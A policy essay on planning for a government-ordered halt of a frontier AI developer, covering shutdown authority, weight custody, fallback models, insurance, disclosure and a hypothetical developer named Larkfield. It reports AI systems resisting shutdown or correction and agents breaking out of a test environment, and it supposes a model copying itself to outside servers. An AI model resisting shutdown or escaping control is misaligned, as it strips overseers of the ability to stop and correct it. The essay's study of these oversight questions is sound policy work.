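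An AI developer's plan needs some things that a bank's does not, such as custody of the model's weights and a test for deciding whether a halted model can return to use. A bank can reopen without proving that banking is safe. An AI system might also act to avoid being shut down. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, found only two cases of resistance among 1,213 recorded incidents: a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it in 2025. His data end in May 2026, so they don't cover the incident two months later when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment.

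### Who gives the order, and what it stops

Under many current rules, the company decides whether a danger is serious enough to require a halt. A plan needs triggers that someone else can check, such as an outside tester's finding, a serious incident, or a refusal to admit inspectors.

The decision to halt a model could follow the procedure for taking over a large bank. The government's AI testers would recommend a halt, one cabinet secretary would decide, and a court would review the order within a day or so while the model stayed off. Perez recommends that emergency orders give reasons, name the activity to be stopped, and expire soon unless officials show they are still needed. An order should also state the conditions for restarting and who can certify that the developer has met them. None of the 40 AI laws, standards and company policies he surveyed says who may authorize a restart.

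An expiry date protects companies from orders that remain in force after the reasons for them have gone, but it also gives investors a chance to lobby against renewal. If share prices were falling, officials could let an order lapse without announcing a reversal. Requiring them to publish their reasons for letting it lapse would make this harder.

Only a few companies would need such a plan. For example, the legal obligations Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

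Mehta would also scale requirements to the damage a model could do. His measure multiplies the computing power used in training by two scores between 0 and 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for its reach into other systems. A model with 100 units of computing power, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 would score 40, while the same model in a closed laboratory, with a reach of 0.05, would score 4. Reach can grow quickly, so Mehta sets a minimum for very capable models. Reach matters most for a wind-down plan because it roughly indicates how many people would lose a service.

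Turning off a model may not stop everything it has started. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order medicine. The developer runs the model, but the agent's program runs on a server the hospital rents from a cloud company. If the developer turns off the model, the program may still send orders the model has already written. If the cloud company shuts down the server, everyone else can still use the model. Neither step cancels a mistaken order that a supplier has already received.

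Perez identifies six places to intervene: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different companies control them, so each company has to know in advance what it must do and be legally bound to do it. The plan also needs a secure way to verify orders, or a criminal could shut down a hospital's software by impersonating an official.

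Voluntary cooperation may not be enough. Security companies and internet registries formed a voluntary coalition against the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008. A participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do."

### Critical functions and their substitutes

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, offers financial companies a method for finding out which uses of AI they could not do without. A company first asks how badly an important service would suffer if the AI failed. It then puts the AI in one of three classes:

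- Substitutable: another model could take over within an acceptable time.
- Degradable: staff or simpler software could provide a reduced service.
- Irreducible: nothing else could do the work.

Critical services that cannot run without AI need the most attention, including plans for leaving the provider. Critical services that have an alternative to AI need to rehearse switching to it regularly. Less important uses need only monitoring or ordinary care.

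A bank's AI customer assistant is degradable as long as the bank keeps a staffed call center. If the bank lays off the staff, the assistant becomes irreducible even though the technology is the same. A model that detects suspicious payments is also irreducible if the bank has scrapped its old software. Shelby warns that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control." A hospital that claims it can return to paper should have to run on paper for a day.

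Customers have to do most of the work of identifying what depends on a model, because the developer often doesn't know what they use it for. The developer or a regulator could then combine what customers report, because a model might have no single critical use but support hundreds of smaller ones that would all fail at once if it were shut down.

Britain already has a legal framework for part of this. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate companies as critical third parties if their failure would threaten the financial system. Financial regulators published rules for these companies in November 2024, and Shelby reports that observers expect major AI and cloud providers to be designated. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force since January 2025, also provides for oversight of critical technology suppliers.

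Both sets of rules are meant to keep services running. One regulator could therefore press a developer to stay online while another ordered it to shut down. The rules should state that a safety order takes priority and that a halt is one of the disruptions companies must prepare for.

When the government halted Fable 5, customers could switch to Anthropic's older models. A plan could require every large developer to keep at least one older model ready, to have enough chips to run it, and to let customers test it in advance. Outside testers would need to examine the older model too, because it might share the newer one's flaw.

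Competitors might not have enough spare capacity to replace a large developer. Suppose the halted company handles 30 percent of AI requests, and its competitors handle the other 70 percent and can each take on a tenth more. They could absorb 7 of the 30 percentage points, less than a quarter of the lost service, so the plan would have to set which customers are served first, such as hospitals before advertising agencies. Competitors could also run their models on the halted developer's idle servers, and the fees would help pay the developer's rent.

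Critical users in allied countries should have the same priority as American ones. Some of these users may have a copy of the model in a local data center, and a government whose hospitals relied on it might refuse to let the operator turn it off. Bank regulators have a similar problem when a foreign authority won't release a subsidiary's cash. Governments would need to agree beforehand on the order of shutdown and replacement.

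### Custody of the weights

The plan should list every copy of a model's weights, including those held by cloud companies, and who will secure them. US regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models. As Perez describes, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete algorithms it had built with customers' photos without proper consent, and gave the pharmacy chain Rite Aid a similar order over facial recognition. In both cases the agency relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied, which is weak protection when a secret copy could be worth billions of dollars.

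Sealing the weights is usually a better first step than deleting them. Investigators need the model to find out what went wrong, and the developer may need it to design a fix. The company could encrypt the weights and divide the key among itself, a government laboratory and a court-appointed custodian, so that none of them could run the model alone. Dividing the key would also guard against misuse by officials, which Mehta treats as a serious danger of giving the government power over AI labs.

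*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) judged that securing model weights adequately would take significant effort. There were not yet working prototypes of models that run only on particular hardware, which would make a stolen copy harder to use.

Bankruptcy creates another risk, because a trustee has to raise money for creditors and may do so by selling the model weights, possibly the company's most valuable asset. US bankruptcy law offers some protection, because it lets regulators keep enforcing safety rules even while it suspends most creditors' claims. In *Midlantic* (1986), the Supreme Court also held that a trustee could not abandon a site containing contaminated oil in violation of state safety laws.

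It is unclear how courts would apply these rules to model weights. Many companies and governments would want a powerful model, whereas contaminated oil has few willing buyers. Congress could settle the matter by making a safety order binding on any buyer and barring lenders from seizing weights while the order is in force.

### Staff, leases and a reserve

The people who know how to secure a halted model may be the first to leave. Much of their pay may be in shares that have just lost value, and competitors will be eager to hire them. A plan could promise cash bonuses to named safety and security staff if they stay. The company should agree to these bonuses in advance, because bankruptcy law restricts retention bonuses, especially for executives.

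Data center leases matter most if the whole company closes. A bankrupt tenant can give up a lease, and the law limits the landlord's claim for future rent to one year's rent or 15 percent of the remaining lease, whichever is greater, but no more than three years' rent. For a lease with 12 years left at $1 billion a year, courts that apply the 15 percent to the remaining time would allow a claim for 1.8 years' rent, or $1.8 billion. The landlord might collect only part of that and then have trouble repaying its lenders.

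This limit may not cover contracts for computing services, which differ from building leases. It would help more if the contracts let another company quickly take over the space and run models that regulators consider safe. Lenders could also agree in advance not to demand early repayment for 60 days after a safety order.

An orderly closure might cost less than the size of these companies suggests. Suppose a developer keeps 500 security staff for two years at $1 million each a year, for a total of $1 billion. Running an older model for critical customers for six months at $400 million a month adds $2.4 billion. Storage, inspections and lawyers add another $600 million, bringing the total to $4 billion, less than 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. These figures are illustrative and exclude rent and debts, but they suggest the largest developers could afford to set aside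 a reserve. An outside fund should hold the money, as in Germany's arrangement for nuclear waste, so that it would survive the developer's bankruptcy.

### Insurance and loss-absorbing debt

Compensating the victims of an AI disaster could cost far more than closing a company. Trout (2025) estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves, but Trout found that several start-ups would probably go bankrupt and leave victims only partly compensated.

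His financial data are from mid-2025, when he put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion. The company's share sale in November 2026 alone raised four times his $20 billion figure. Smaller developers are still exposed, and even a rich one could quickly run short of money, because a disaster that led to a halt would cut its income and share price just as victims filed their claims.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, recommends requiring leading developers to buy catastrophe coverage, ideally from a mutual insurer that they own together. Each developer would then lose money if another was careless. US nuclear plant operators have a mutual insurer, which requires its members to join an industry body that inspects their plants.

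The policy should compensate victims and perhaps cover customers' switching costs. If it also reimbursed shareholders for profits lost after a halt, developers would have less reason to avoid a halt.

A bail-in of long-term bonds could reduce a developer's debts, but it would not produce cash to pay security staff. A catastrophe bond would provide cash, because investors pay in advance and lose their money if a specified event occurs. Insurers use such bonds to cover hurricane losses. A $4 billion bond that paid out after a safety order could fund the closure in the example above.

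The price of that bond would also show how likely investors thought a halt was. Mehta points out that AI has no market in which lenders continually reassess a developer's risk, as they do for banks. Bondholders would have a reason to lobby against a halt, but their $4 billion would be tiny compared with what shareholders had at stake.

### Trading halts, disclosure and central bank lending

Trading halts give investors time to read an announcement, but they don't change what the shares are worth. US exchanges stop all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, and again if the loss reaches 13 percent. At 20 percent, they close for the day. Falls of 7 percent triggered halts four times in March 2020.

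The Securities and Exchange Commission can also suspend trading in one company's shares for up to ten business days. A long suspension could backfire, because investors who needed cash would sell other AI shares instead. A few hours would usually be enough for the developer to publish the facts.

Listed US companies generally have four business days to report a major event, which is too long for a safety halt. Officials should give the order after markets close on a Friday, and the government and the company should announce it together before trading resumes. They may have to keep details of the danger secret, but they can say which models are off, which are still running, and when they will review the decision. Without that information, investors would have to guess whether the government meant to stop the whole industry.

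The Federal Reserve has had less freedom to rescue individual companies since 2010. Its emergency lending programs must be open to a broad group of borrowers, exclude insolvent companies, and have the Treasury secretary's approval. The Fed could still support the corporate bond market, as it did in 2020, or lend to banks that had lost access to funding. A plan should identify solvent borrowers at risk, such as utilities that have borrowed to serve data centers. The Fed would have trouble lending against AI chips, because a broad halt would destroy much of their resale value.

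### Whether the law is a tighter limit than the market

A wind-down plan is of little use if nobody has the authority to order a halt. Perez studied how often that authority was missing, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately classified 1,400 incidents. Perez resolved their disagreements under rules he had set in advance and judged many of the hardest cases himself.

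AI was central to the harm in 1,213 incidents, and in 972 of those nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. In 340 of these 972 cases, a means of stopping it was available but no one used it. In the other 632, stopping it was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

These results depend on difficult judgments. The two AI systems agreed only 60 percent of the time on whether a stop was feasible. Perez also counted harmful AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, as a legal problem, although he acknowledges that nobody can reliably screen it out in advance.

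The result reverses for the systems most relevant to a halt. Among AI systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Technology was also missing in 51 of the 64 cases where the harm was physical. The figure of 506 therefore mostly describes problems like deepfakes and biased software. The 30 cases are only a rough guide to advanced AI, since most involved vehicles or robots and just six involved software agents.

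The study also can't show how often fear of a market crash prevented a halt, because it did not record motives. A case where an official had the power to act but held back out of worry about share prices would look the same as the other unused stops among the 340.

Perez's survey of existing rules is stronger evidence of a legal gap. Only seven of the 40 sets of rules he examined include a binding requirement or power to stop an AI system or service. Only one of those provisions, in the EU's AI Act, applies to general-purpose models. It lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

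The United States has no comparable law, so officials relied on export rules in June 2026. Two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, but Congress has not passed it. The act would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain incidents and would require developers to preserve the weights. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

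Private groups are instead seeking a halt through the courts. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits say in their complaint that no other industry is allowed to treat unsafe products, "much less ones that could kill us all," as inevitable.

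The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and using AI to improve itself. No court had ruled on the case by mid-November.

The suit faces serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that the practice cost them money or property, although California's Supreme Court has let some organizations count the resources they spent opposing it as such a loss. No statute clearly bans building superintelligence. Private-law claims accounted for only 13 of the 241 stops that Perez recorded.

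The companies' market value could also work against the plaintiffs if they sought an order before trial. A California judge has to weigh the harm to each side, and private plaintiffs normally have to post a bond to cover the defendants' losses if the order proves mistaken. A bond covering even a small part of the AI companies' potential losses would be far more than four nonprofits could pay.

The law was not much of an obstacle to briefly halting one company's model in June 2026, because officials found a power they could use within hours. A lack of legal authority looks like a bigger obstacle than the market to a long halt of the whole US industry, since a president willing to accept a market crash would still need a law that could survive in court. The two obstacles are connected, because highly valued companies can spend heavily on lobbying against such a law.

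### A weekend with and without a plan

Larkfield is a hypothetical AI developer with a market value of $900 billion. On a Friday afternoon, government testers find that its newest model can copy itself to outside servers, which an older model cannot do. Of Larkfield's 50,000 business customers, 400 use the new model for critical functions, including a hospital group that uses it to decide which emergency patients to see first.

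| New York time | Without a plan | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6 p.m. | Officials telephone Larkfield. Lawyers argue about which law applies. | A cabinet secretary signs an order under a law written for this purpose. Larkfield verifies it. |
| Friday, 7 p.m. | The model is still running with full internet access. | Larkfield cuts the model's access to the internet and outside tools, then starts moving the 400 critical customers to the older model. |
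| Friday, 10 p.m. | Larkfield shuts the model off for everyone at once. Agents stop halfway through payments. | Larkfield shuts the model off. Customers check a list of unfinished payments. |
| Saturday, 2 a.m. | The hospital's software fails. Few nurses on duty have sorted patients without it. | The hospital uses the older model, with extra nurses on duty as rehearsed. |
| Saturday, noon | Nobody has a full list of the weights' locations. | Three cloud companies have sealed their copies, and inspectors are checking them. |
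| Sunday, noon | Competitors are trying to hire the security team. Lenders threaten to demand repayment. | The team's bonuses take effect. Lenders have already agreed to wait 60 days. |
| Sunday, 6 p.m. | Stock futures open amid rumors that every developer will have to shut down. | Investors have read a joint statement naming the model and a review date. |
| Monday, 9:30 a.m. | Larkfield's shares open with no reliable information. | Trading in Larkfield starts an hour late, after a call with investors. |

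The plan could limit the fall in Larkfield's shares but not prevent it. Suppose a permanent halt would reduce the company's value by 60 percent and a temporary one by 5 percent. Without a plan, investors might think the two equally likely, so the shares would fall by 32.5 percent, or about $293 billion. If the plan persuaded them that the chance of a permanent halt was only 20 percent, the shares would fall by 16 percent, or $144 billion. But if testers believed that nobody could fix the model, a statement honestly saying so would make the shares fall further.

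An order covering every leading developer would be much harder to manage than an order covering one. A hospital that planned to fall back on an older model might find that model shut off too, and would then have to rely on its nurses alone. Planning does more to protect people who use AI than people who own AI shares, because investors would lose the profits they expected from the whole industry, and a joint statement could not restore them.

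### Objections to planning

Officials may ignore a wind-down plan in a crisis, as the Swiss government did with Credit Suisse's. But parts of an AI plan would be useful even if officials improvised the rest. A list of critical customers would help officials whichever legal power they used, and rehearsals would show which parts of the plan were unrealistic.

Putting a developer on an official list of important companies might lead investors to expect a government rescue. Large banks' borrowing advantage has shrunk since the post-2008 reforms, which offers some reassurance that such expectations can be reduced. The plan should protect customers and security staff and state that shareholders and long-term lenders will bear losses. Trout warns that emergency help or favorable government contracts could still act as a hidden subsidy.

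Companies could also write plans that look better than they are. Mehta describes how banks chose favorable assumptions when calculating their own risk. International rules now stop a bank's result from falling below 72.5 percent of the standard calculation. If the standard method puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at $100 billion and its own model puts them at $50 billion, the bank has to use at least $72.5 billion. Mehta proposes similar standard scores for AI, along with outside audits. Surprise drills would be harder to game than paperwork, although regulators would have to limit them to avoid harming patients.

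A government could abuse its power to halt AI by punishing a company it disliked. The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic makes this a real concern. Requiring published reasons, court review and expiry dates would help, but an administration could still find a pretext for a short order.

No domestic plan can stop a foreign rival. Barnett and colleagues found that governments already had the technology to track chip shipments and inspect data centers, but most plans for an international halt also relied on tools that were far from ready, such as controls built into chips. They suggested that a pause in the production of new AI chips would be easier to verify because the factories are few, large and expensive, but such a pause would not turn off the chips that rivals already own. A wind-down plan could make it easier for a country to join an agreement, but its rivals would still need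 their own reasons to sign.
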